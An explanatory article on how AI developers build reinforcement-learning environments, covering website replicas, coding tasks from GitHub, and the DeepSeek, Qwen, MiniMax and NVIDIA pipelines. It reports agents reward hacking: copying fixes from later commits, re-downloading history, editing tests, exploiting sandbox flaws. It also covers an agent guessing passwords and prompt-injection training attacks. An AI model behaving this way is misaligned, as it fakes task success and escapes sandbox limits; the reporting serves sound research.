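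Models could write rubrics much more cheaply than lawyers or bankers can. Foody argues that this fails when a model writes criteria for its own mistakes, because it might get half of them right and half wrong. He accepts that a stronger model can write tasks for a weaker one, and that programs can sometimes grade code or computer security without an expert. Foody has a financial interest in this argument, because Mercor earns its money from human experts. Kourabi and Patel are more optimistic about rubrics written by models, but they found that laboratories mostly used ones written by people in January 2026.

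Some vendors use rubrics even where a database is available. Scale AI grades its MCP environments with a model and rubrics, while its imitation websites also have state checks. Errors by the grading model can therefore affect scores on simple office tasks as well as on professional writing.

### What replicas leave out

An agent trained on a replica with buttons that do nothing can learn to expect that every task has a single, trouble-free way to complete it. Amazon AGI Lab calls this the "happy path" and warns that agents trained on it fail as soon as a real website behaves differently.

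Mishra shows two such failures from early training runs, both on the simple task of submitting an expense. In one, the agent enters the amount and clicks the button, but its session has expired and a sign-in page appears. It guesses passwords until the account locks. In the other, it clicks a "Submit" button inside an advertisement, lands on a different website and starts to enter personal details.

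Mishra's remedy is to put these obstacles into the replica, along with slow pages, pop-ups and layouts that move. In a later rollout, the agent avoids the advertisement and hands control to a simulated user, who signs in. This single demonstration does not show how often the trained agent behaves well.

Adding obstacles can make an environment less repeatable. If a page loads slowly in some rollouts but not in others, their scores are not comparable. A builder can avoid this by making the delay part of the starting state, so that it occurs in every rollout.

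*How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can't replace*, another Amazon article, describes old business software with fields that reject an entry until the user has saved a different one, and forms that reset because a background process has restarted. Daily users have learned to work around these problems, and a replica that omits them is easier to use than the original.

Invented records tend to be too tidy. Turing's CEO Bench simulates a company whose bank statements, payroll and sales mostly agree, but Turing deliberately leaves some figures that do not match, so the agent must decide which to trust. Developers can also buy realistic records. In October 2026 the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments, according to Stanciuc.

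Most replicas also lack other people. Foody says most people he asks tell him that 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve dealing with others, but he estimates that about 1% of AI evaluations test this. Both figures are informal. Some environments do include simulated colleagues, such as TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in an imitation software company. Foody expects "virtual coworkers" to become much more common.

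A replica shows a product as it was on the day someone copied it. When the company moves a menu or changes a form, the replica goes out of date. An agent may still learn general habits from it, such as checking that a form has saved.

Poorly made replicas can also spoil training by adding bugs that the real product doesn't have, although the real product's own bugs are worth copying. If a copied checkout never completes an order, every rollout fails and the model learns nothing. If it completes orders without payment, the model may learn to skip paying. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy, AI-made copies still accepted that there are good reasons to copy websites.

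For this reason, Jason Laster, who leads the building of simulated websites at Amazon AGI Lab, argues that reproducing every quirk of an interface matters more than building thousands of basic environments (Making Mind podcast, *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster*, 2026). By that standard, the reported number of sites OpenAI bought is a poor guide to their training value, because nobody has published an assessment of how closely they match the originals.

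## Coding environments made from software repositories: MiniMax and Qwen

Code is the most plentiful kind of environment because developers have already published most of what a task needs. For office work, a vendor has to copy the software and pay experts to write the tasks. Sites such as GitHub host repositories, each of which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. A user reports a bug in a note called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. When a merged pull request includes tests, a laboratory can use the issue as the instruction, the change as a known solution and the tests as the grader.

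### From a merged change to a task

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the conversion for the cloud company Nebius. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from projects written mostly in Python.

1. **Select.** They kept merged changes that resolved a single issue, touched no more than 15 files and included tests. About 153,400 remained. The pipeline splits each one into a solution and its tests.
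2. **Build a container.** A language model reads files such as the project's README and writes installation instructions. If the installation fails, the model reads the error and tries again. This worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories.
3. **Test the old code.** At least one of the new tests must fail, or the tests do not detect the problem.
4. **Test the repaired code.** Every test that failed must now pass, and every test that passed must still pass.

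This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or 4.7% of the original pull requests. During training, the agent gets the issue and the old code, and the grader runs the tests on the agent's changes.

Step 4 covers only the tests that came with the change, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) runs the project's full test suite instead, repeats the validation three times, and drops any task whose results vary. It contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

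Using a model to write installation instructions for the 21,692 repositories attempted cost about $1,900, or six cents per finished task. Building the containers took 26,400 hours of computing, which would add less than a dollar per task even at a dollar an hour. Vendors charge $200 to $2,000 per task, so they have to offer something that a laboratory cannot extract from GitHub on its own.

A repository contains a limited number of documented bug fixes. *SWE-smith* (2025) avoids this limit by inserting bugs into working code so that existing tests fail. It produced 267 tasks from the web framework Flask, compared with 11 in SWE-bench, the standard benchmark of real bug fixes. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) counts 50,000 SWE-smith tasks from 128 repositories and finds a strong bias towards logic errors, with mismatches between components underrepresented even though they are common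 in large projects. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make inserted bugs more realistic by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into buggy code.

### MiniMax's 200,000 environments

In February 2026 the Chinese laboratory MiniMax announced its M2.5 model, which it had trained in "more than 200,000 real-world environments" and over ten programming languages. The announcement does not define "environment". According to the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), its pipeline is meant to build a container for each pull request. If MiniMax counts each container as an environment, 200,000 is roughly the number of tasks, and the number of repositories is much smaller. It would be about 13,000 at 15 tasks per repository, the average in the Qwen collection described below.

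The same announcement also mentions "hundreds of thousands" of environments made from MiniMax's own tasks and workspaces. MiniMax's *Forge*, a post about the system that ran the training, reports more than 100,000 "agent scaffolds and environments", which includes harnesses. The figures could all be true, but they count different things, so 200,000 is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

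The technical report is more informative about what the tasks contain. MiniMax sorts pull requests by type, because a test that works for a bug fix may not work for other changes:

| Task | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug | failing tests now pass, and passing tests still pass |
| Add a feature | the newly added tests pass |
| Make code faster | tests still pass and show a stable, significant gain in speed |
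| Write a test | the agent's test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code |
| Review code | a second model checks the agent's findings |

MiniMax also inserts extra bugs and merges neighbouring changes into longer repairs.

A separate pipeline, Terminal-Gym, creates command-line tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. MiniMax keeps posts with an accepted answer that describe a problem a script can check inside a Linux container. For example, a question about a backup script that never runs could become a container with a faulty schedule and a test for whether the backup appears. An agent writes the container's setup file and the test, and repairs them until the test works. The pipeline then removes hints such as file paths from the instruction and favours versions that a reference model fails more often. Unlike a pull request, a Stack Overflow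 post comes without a developer's tests, so the test depends more on the model that wrote it.

MiniMax trained its models with hundreds of kinds of harness and thousands of tool-call formats after finding that the harness greatly affected performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, M2.5 scored 80.2% with the Claude Code harness, 79.7% with Droid and 76.1% with OpenCode.

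The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a model trained on attempts from one harness improved much less when it used another. Training with OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while training with SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. These results suggest why it matters to train with a variety of harnesses. Adding more repositories would not by itself fix the poor transfer.

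### Qwen's SWE-Universe

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team, reports 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories. This count is larger than MiniMax's, and the paper defines an environment more clearly, as one pull request with its own container and grader. Most of the pull requests came with an issue, but for 90,571 the team used the pull request's title and description as the instruction.

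An agent builds each environment using a command line and two tools that switch the code between its buggy and repaired versions. It writes a grading script that runs the developers' tests or, if those are hard to run, new tests of its own. The script must fail on the buggy version and pass on the repaired one. Letting the agent revise failed scripts raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

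DeepSeek uses the same before-and-after check for its coding tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider it insufficient. The building agent can cheat by writing a script that searches the source file for a line from the known fix. Such a script can distinguish the two versions without running any code, but during training it would reject a correct fix that was written differently. The Qwen team therefore has a model inspect every script and reject those that only match text. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that passed the before-and-after check 85.0% of the time, but only 77.8% also passed this inspection.

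SWE-Universe converts far more of its candidates than the Nebius pipelines do:

| Collection | Pull requests at the start | Candidates after filtering | Finished tasks | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | about 450,000, all linked to issues | 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million of all kinds | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5% |
| SWE-Universe, issue-linked part | 33.3 million of all kinds | about 1 million | 717,122 | about 72% |

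The difference comes partly from a better builder, since the Qwen team trained a model for this job and gave it many attempts, and partly from a looser standard, since the script does not have to run the project's full test suite. Some instructions are incomplete, and some tests do not match the instructions. A model that the team built to judge quality rated the collection about equal to SWE-rebench, but it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

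Qwen also has a different collection of almost the same size. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes about 800,000 tasks that the team made by inserting bugs into repositories from existing datasets.

Reinforcement learning in SWE-Universe raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The team also applied its method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but the team gives no earlier score for comparison. The first result is good evidence that models can learn useful skills from the environments, but it does not show that having 800,000 of them helps, because the team did not train the same model on a smaller set.

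Training on even a few thousand tasks can produce a large gain. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,606 tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%.

### Answers left in the environment

A repository's history is useful for making tasks, but it also lets agents cheat. Git, the program that stores the history, records each change as a commit. Many containers hold commits made after the bug, including the one that fixed it. An agent can list these commits with a single command and copy the fix.

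Liu and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to look at later commits. In a run without protection against this, the share of rollouts that did so rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking at later commits added 0.30 to the average reward, so training kept reinforcing the behavior.

The obvious remedy is to delete the later history. This can fail without warning, and the team once trained for 240 steps before discovering that the history had not been deleted. It now checks each container for leftover branches and links to outside copies of the repository.

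Deleting the history does not stop an agent from downloading it again. Late in the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents reconnected their repositories to GitHub or fetched fresh copies. The Qwen team blocks any command that combines a repository link with a download tool, but keeps internet access because agents need it to read documentation and install packages. Liu and colleagues block direct internet access and supply packages through a controlled server. Such a server also has to withhold newer releases of the project under repair, or an agent could do what Xiaomi's agent did with pytest.

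Finished code can also remain elsewhere in the container. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied the missing function from a build folder or a parallel source directory. The developers removed these leftover versions. They also restore the original test files before grading in case the agent has edited them.

Since builders cannot foresee every shortcut, the Qwen team also monitors what agents do. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it describes a monitor that reads the whole rollout and lowers the reward for actions such as looking up the original pull request. A reviewing agent regularly searches recent rollouts for new tricks to add to the list. The average results on three versions of SWE-bench were:

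| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Solved with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passing the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A laboratory that looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. But the monitor also determines which solutions count as clean, so any shortcut it misses inflates the result.

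Cheating can inflate benchmark scores in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen model cheated 19 times in 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The model solved 65% of the tasks with the history and internet available, and 50% without them.

### Tests that accept the wrong repair

An agent can also earn a reward for bad work without looking for a shortcut. Liu and colleagues used a model to write plausible but wrong repairs for 17,861 tasks that had passed the before-and-after check. In 5,351 of those tasks (30%), a wrong repair earned full reward.

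One task came from Pillow, an image-processing library, where a function for inverting images crashed on pure black-and-white ones. The test called the function but did not check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

Tests can also reject correct work. In another task, a program's help text omitted one of its options. Adding the option to the text solved the problem, but the test failed because it required the function to return the text instead of printing it, a requirement missing from the issue.

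To test how much these faults matter, the team strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks, then trained one model with the new tests and another with the originals. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other had not exceeded 55.5% after 350 steps. Only the tests differed, so this is good evidence that weak tests make training less effective, although most of the team's comparisons are based on a single run.

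### What tests cannot grade

Tests check what a program does in particular cases, so code can pass them even if other engineers would not want to maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of open-source projects to review patches from five models. It found that many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged.

Tests are also a poor way to judge how a website looks or feels to use. The Qwen team therefore operates the page in a real browser and has a model score the recording against a rubric. When the grader was given only code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. MiniMax uses a similar method for applications that agents build from scratch. Its grading agent first tries to start the application and fails it immediately if it does not start. Otherwise, the agent tries the buttons and forms, then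 judges the design.

Users often leave out part of what they want, and tests can't check unstated requirements. The Qwen team looked for these requirements in 125,528 records of engineers at its company working with a coding assistant. A model labelled each of the engineers' replies after the opening request as approval, rejection or neither. It labelled 20.0% as negative and only 3.5% as positive, since satisfied users usually just moved on to the next job. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks.

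Some software is missing from these collections because it is hard to package. Badertdinov and colleagues limit SWE-rebench V2 to projects that run in one container, which excludes many systems that use several services, external databases or message queues.

Vendors try to supply tasks that pull requests don't cover. In 2025 Mechanize proposed having agents rebuild existing programs from a detailed specification and grading the results against the originals. These tasks can be much longer than a bug fix, but comparing the two programs' behaviour doesn't measure how readable the new code is. In the businesses that Bespoke Labs simulates, an agent may have to diagnose a problem before it can fix it.

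## DeepSeek-V3.2's published inventory of agent tasks

MiniMax and Qwen published large totals for coding, but laboratories also train agents to search the web, analyse data and make plans, and they rarely reveal the mix. DeepSeek did so in December 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an open model that it ranked close to GPT-5 in reasoning. The report includes an itemised list of the agent tasks used in training:

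| Kind of task | Tasks | Share | Tools | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 50,275 | 59% | real | synthesised |
| Repair code | 24,667 | 29% | real | extracted from the internet |
| Solve problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | real | extracted from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | synthesised | synthesised |
| Total | 85,267 | 100% | | |

All 1,827 environments synthesised for DeepSeek-V3.2 belong to the general tasks, at about 2.4 tasks each. The other 80,850 tasks use tools that already existed. Dividing the totals in the paper's introduction, "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts", therefore gives a misleading average of about 47 tasks per environment.

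The count of 1,827 environments also excludes the tens of thousands of containers DeepSeek built for coding tasks. If each coding task has its own container, V3.2 had about 26,500 environments under Qwen's rule of counting each container as one environment.

DeepSeek does not publish the number of rollouts per task, so each task type's share of the list may not match how much the model practised it. The list also covers only agent tasks. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search, and used their output as worked examples for the final model. It then trained the final model by reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness together.

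### Real tools without real users

The agent used live web-search services for search tasks, ordinary programming tools for coding tasks, and Jupyter notebooks, which run code piece by piece, for interpreter tasks. DeepSeek states that the prompts for these tasks were extracted from the internet or generated, "rather than obtained from actual user interactions". Models also wrote the prompts for the general tasks, which brings the synthetic share of all prompts to about 64%.

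An extracted instruction, such as a GitHub issue, can describe a real problem a user had, but the user wrote it for the project's developers, who know the code, not for an agent.

DeepSeek used agents to produce the search questions. The system picks an obscure subject from a large collection of web pages. One agent researches the subject and turns the findings into a question with an answer. DeepSeek can set how many leads this agent follows and how far. Several other agents, running different versions of the model with different instructions, then try to answer the question. A checking agent searches for evidence on every answer, and DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is correct and all the others are wrong.

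This makes the questions hard and removes many that have more than one valid answer, but it favours quiz questions about obscure facts over requests such as finding a suitable used car. DeepSeek tried to correct for this by adding examples from its older training data in which searching helped, graded with rubrics. DeepSeek does not state how many it added or who wrote the original requests.

### How DeepSeek generated the general tasks

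For the general tasks, an agent built the software as well as the instructions. It started with a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool.

1. The agent finds or invents data, such as hotels and their prices, and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for the category, each of them a function.
3. It proposes a simple task, with a solution and a grader written in Python. The solution may call the tools and perform logical steps, but it cannot read the database directly. If the grader rejects the solution, the agent revises one or the other until they agree.
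4. It makes the task harder in stages and updates the solution and grader each time. If the tools no longer suffice, it writes more.
5. DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning on the results and keeps only tasks that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

The rule in step 3 guarantees that an agent with the same tools can produce an answer that the grader accepts. Step 5 removes tasks that are far too hard for the model. A task with a 2% pass rate has an 87% chance of being kept, while one with a 0.1% pass rate has about a 10% chance. DeepSeek reports only that it had "thousands" of tasks before this filter, so the share it discarded is unknown.

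Neither check detects a grader that is too lenient, since a lenient grader makes a task easier to pass. The same agent writes the instruction, the solution and the grader. If it overlooks one of the user's conditions in both the solution and the grader, the solution will still pass, and training will reward plans that break the condition.

### A three-day trip from Hangzhou

DeepSeek prints one of these tasks in full. A user wants an itinerary for 1–3 October 2025, starting from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may appear twice, and everything must be in the city where the user stays that day. On the second day, the other limits depend on the price of the hotel:

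| Hotel, per night | Lunch and dinner | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 yuan or more | both restaurants rated at least 4.0, total under 350 yuan | under 120 yuan |
| 500–800 yuan | at least one restaurant rated 4.0 or higher | under 180 yuan |
| 200–500 yuan | at least one restaurant rated 3.2 or higher | no limit |

The agent has 15 tools, 14 of which look up information. For example, get_all_hotels_by_city lists a city's hotels, and get_infos_by_hotel returns chosen details about one of them. No tool finds every hotel below a given price, so the agent has to combine several calls. The last tool, submit_result, submits the plan, which names a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants for each day.

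DeepSeek chose tasks like this because a good plan is hard to find but easy to check. If the database had ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 20 restaurants and 20 attractions, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ plans without repeats. The grader would only have to check the one the agent submits.

That number overstates the difficulty of this task. If the three cities differ and every place is in the right city, no hotel or attraction can appear twice. The agent can also avoid the strictest limits by choosing a second-day hotel for 200–500 yuan, if the city has one. It then needs only one restaurant with a rating of 3.2. The agent mostly has to read the conditions carefully and look up the right details.

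The task also leaves out much of what makes travel planning difficult. The tools provide weather and transport information, but the user sets no conditions on either. A grader that enforced only the stated rules would accept a plan with a ten-hour journey every day. The agent never has to make a booking, deal with a sold-out hotel or ask the user what matters most.

### How hard the tasks were

DeepSeek gave 50 randomly chosen general tasks to four models and measured how many they solved within one, two and four attempts:

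| Model | One attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 75% | 82% |

V3.2-Exp, an experimental predecessor of V3.2, generated the tasks. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails, provided it builds them up gradually and has a program to check the answers. GPT-5 solved 82% of the sample within four attempts, so few of V3.2-Exp's failures can be due to impossible tasks.

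V3.2-Exp solved 26% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If it had had a 12% chance on every task, it would have solved about 40%, so some tasks must have been fairly easy for it and many almost impossible. With just 50 tasks, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance, but the 50-point gap between GPT-5 and V3.2-Exp is too large for that.

### Whether the training carried over to new tools

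In a separate experiment, DeepSeek tested whether training on the synthetic general tasks helps a model use tools it has not seen. It trained a version of V3.2 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, using only those tasks. It switched off the model's long reasoning during this training to make the tasks' effect easier to isolate.

The test used three public benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a second model plays the customer. MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark give the agent tools through MCP servers for services such as GitHub. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports substantial gains on all three. DeepSeek compared this model with V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and code, and found that this narrower training did not improve the scores.

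The gains over the starting model are good evidence that synthetic tasks can teach skills that transfer to unfamiliar tools. The comparison with training on search and code is weaker evidence, because V3.2-Exp is a different model with its own training history. A fairer test would have trained two copies of the same model for the same number of steps, one on general tasks and the other on search and code.

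DeepSeek also did not repeat the experiment with fewer environments, so it is unclear whether all 1,827 were necessary. DeepSeek names only one category, travel planning, so the collection could span hundreds of kinds of work or consist of many variations on a few.

DeepSeek also cites the finished model's scores as evidence of transfer, because the environments and tools in these benchmarks were absent from its reinforcement learning:

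| Benchmark | V3.2 | Best other open model tested | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 80.3 | 76.9 (MiniMax M2) | 85.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MCP-Universe | 45.9 | 35.6 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 50.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MCP-Mark | 38.0 | 24.4 (MiniMax M2) | 50.9 (GPT-5) |
| Tool-Decathlon | 35.2 | 17.6 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 38.6 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

V3.2 was well ahead of the other open models on three of the four benchmarks, but these scores reflect all of its training, not just the 4,417 general tasks. Its ability to reason at length clearly contributed, since without it, its MCP-Mark score fell from 38.0 to 26.5 and its Tool-Decathlon score from 35.2 to 25.6.

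In both the benchmarks and the training, the agent calls functions that have written descriptions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it can operate software with a mouse and keyboard.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of its next model, V4, on 24 April, and V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Their technical reports explain more about how DeepSeek makes and runs environments, but neither repeats the itemised list or gives a total number of agent tasks.

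*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training that largely follows V3.2's, except in the last stage. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model makes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that specialist models would give to each next token. Training minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the policy of the model in training, π_Eᵢ is the policy of specialist *i*, wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist, and D_KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. V4 had more than ten specialists and V4.1-Flash more than 40. Environments still matter under this method because the specialists learn through reinforcement learning.

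The closest thing to a new task count is the number of sandboxes DeepSeek can run at once, which grew from hundreds of thousands for V4 to millions for V4.1-Flash. This measures computing capacity, not the variety of tasks. If every task has 16 rollouts, each in its own sandbox, 320,000 sandboxes run only 20,000 tasks.

The biggest change is the source of the tasks. For V4, DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult jobs from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 to test coding ability. For V4.1-Flash, it also used real work for training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), employees and outside partners use the latest model in their daily work and can choose to send back records of that use. DeepSeek builds mock tools that copy the input formats, outputs and restrictions of the business software in these records. It also turns failures that employees report into environments, so the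 model can practise what it handled badly.

The V3.2 paper's statement about user interactions therefore no longer describes DeepSeek's methods. The new tasks should be closer to real use, although DeepSeek's employees and partners may ask for different things than the general public does.

DeepSeek also changed how it makes coding tasks. Agents start from a recorded work session or a popular GitHub repository, choose a point in its history and design new work from there, so a task no longer has to reproduce an old bug fix. Several agents then attempt the task, and another inspects the environment and their rollouts for errors, unfair tests and ways to cheat. If the inspecting agent finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and returns it for another check. DeepSeek trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness, and it audits tasks again whenever it reuses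 them.

Despite these checks, some agents exploited newly disclosed security flaws in the sandboxes or obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Others crashed their environments by deleting essential files. DeepSeek now restricts each sandbox's permissions and network access, and counts a crash as a failed attempt.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with several harnesses and tested it with eight configurations. Its scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-development benchmark, and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. DeepSeek concludes that the model's skills transfer well between harnesses. However, most of the harnesses used in the test also appear in the training curves, so the scores partly reflect the model's familiarity with them. Its DeepSWE scores differed widely between two harnesses that do not appear there,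 at 74.2% with mini-SWE and 65.6% with Codex.

DeepSeek credits better data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from this stage of training, since it left its algorithms unchanged. That is plausible, but DeepSeek publishes no experiment that separates the effect of more environments from that of more computing power. V4.1-Flash's gains over V4-Flash also have other causes, since it is almost twice the size and DeepSeek (2026) also credits new pretraining methods. V4.1-Flash scored 54.8% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office workflows, up from 37.7% for V4-Flash.

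An update on 17 October raised that score to 60.5%, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. DeepSeek attributed the update's improvements to reinforcement learning based on "self-feedback" and did not mention new environments.

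## Open collections from NVIDIA and Prime Intellect

DeepSeek published a table of its agent tasks and printed one task in full. The chip company NVIDIA and the start-up Prime Intellect publish environments, so outsiders can run the tasks and read the grading code.

On 4 June 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters designed for long-running agents. It also released environments and much of the training data, which makes the model one of the most open from any developer, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report, describes a stage of reinforcement learning that covered 15 domains at once:

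- agent work: command-line terminals, office and productivity work, software engineering, search, and general tool use
- reasoning: mathematics, programming problems, science, and puzzles about inferring a rule from examples
- conversation: chat, following instructions, producing structured output, and general usability
- safety
- questions about long documents

Only the first group is agent work by definition. Many tasks in the others need just one answer.

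NVIDIA says this release added 15 environments and 1 million tasks, bringing its open total to 55 environments and 2 million tasks. The total covers all Nemotron releases, so Ultra may not have been trained on all of it. An NVIDIA environment usually covers a whole type of task, such as turning questions into database queries, and contains about 36,000 tasks on average. MiniMax's 200,000 environments are probably closer to single tasks, so the two counts are not comparable.

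### The NeMo Gym library

NVIDIA distributes its environments through NeMo Gym, a free software library. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record its growth:

| Version | New environments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0, with Nemotron 3 Super | 17 | database queries, web search, jailbreak detection |
| 0.3.0, with Nemotron 3 Ultra | more than 70 | finance workflows, customer service, formal proofs |
| 0.4.0 | 7 named benchmarks | research physics, text adventures |
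| 0.5.0 | 21 | desktop software, 1,749 legal tasks from Harvey |
| 0.7.0 | no total | websites, retail banking, longer terminal tasks |

Many of these additions are existing benchmarks. NVIDIA counted only 15 new training environments when it launched Ultra, so most of the 70 or more in version 0.3.0 were probably benchmarks or made by others. The list for version 0.5.0 also includes a translation test that grew from 5 to 55 language varieties, and one set of reasoning puzzles offered with six agent designs. The number of environments is therefore growing faster than the number of kinds of work.

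Even the library's current size depends on how an environment is defined. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments* gives a total of more than 90, counting each server that supplies a dataset and a grader. Another version of the list, which also requires a harness and a state and excludes servers that are only reusable parts, gives more than 100.

### How breadth weakens the learning signal

NVIDIA writes that as the number of environments grew, each domain supplied fewer samples to a batch, the set of rollouts used for one update of the model's weights. This diluted the learning signal for each domain and made the domains harder to balance.

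NVIDIA gives a batch size of 8,192, with 16 rollouts per sample. That could mean 8,192 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts in total. The report's account of a later run, which used mostly the same set-up, points to the total. There, 128 prompts made a batch of 2,048, which is 128 × 16. On this reading, each update of the 15-domain run used 8,192 ÷ 16 = 512 tasks. If they were divided equally, the shares would be:

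| Number of equal shares | Tasks in each | Rollouts in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102 | 1,638 |
| 15 | 34 | 546 |
| 55 | 9 | 149 |

Going from five domains to 15 cuts each domain's share of the update from a fifth to a fifteenth and makes that domain's signal noisier. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an average over 34 tasks is about 1.7 times as noisy as one over 102. Some of the 34 tasks will contribute nothing, because GRPO produces no learning signal from a task when all 16 rollouts earn the same reward. A laboratory can compensate with larger batches or more updates, but both require more computing power.

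The model still improved considerably from the mixed training. Its score rose from 14.3% to 31.0% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and from 55.7% to 82.7% on a test of customer service for a telephone company. It gained much less in software engineering, where its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 63.5% to 65.8%. NVIDIA gives dilution as its reason for changing method, but did not base this explanation on an experiment that varied the number of environments.

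A model can also improve when trained on a broader mixture of environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, using a system that adjusts which environments and tasks the model practises on. After 200 steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, though it might have learned faster from fewer environments.

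### Specialist teachers

To fix this, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and then combined their skills in one student. Each teacher has its own data and training method, so its domain does not have to share training batches with all the others.

The safety teacher learns to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to change a customer's record. NVIDIA had one model rewrite each attack until a second model followed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. The grader checks whether the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs.

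Other teacher models rely more on imitation. For office work, NVIDIA trained the teacher on a stronger model's attempts at tasks from the vendor AfterQuery. These tasks require reading files and producing documents or spreadsheets. The search teacher learned from worked examples how to discard old search results when its memory fills up.

To combine the teachers, NVIDIA used on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4. The teacher for each domain scores every token in the student's attempts:

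advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gave it 30%, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student gave it 40%, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Because each token has its own advantage, training no longer relies on a single final reward to determine which steps helped. One rollout per task is enough, so a batch of 1,024 rollouts covers 1,024 tasks, which is twice as many tasks as before with an eighth as many rollouts.

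NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation, training some new teachers from the improved student in between:

| Benchmark | After mixed training | After distillation | Specialist teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional assignments) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
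| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On terminal tasks the student overtook its teacher, especially in data science. NVIDIA suggests that skills from office work may have carried over.

Distillation works poorly when the student model rarely produces attempts like its teacher's, so NVIDIA first trained the student to imitate a small amount of the teachers' training data. Without this warm-up, the student scored only 35.3 on GDPval, which means that much of the gain in office work depended on imitation. For most agent tasks, the student was distilled on single turns rather than whole tasks, because long rollouts slowed training.

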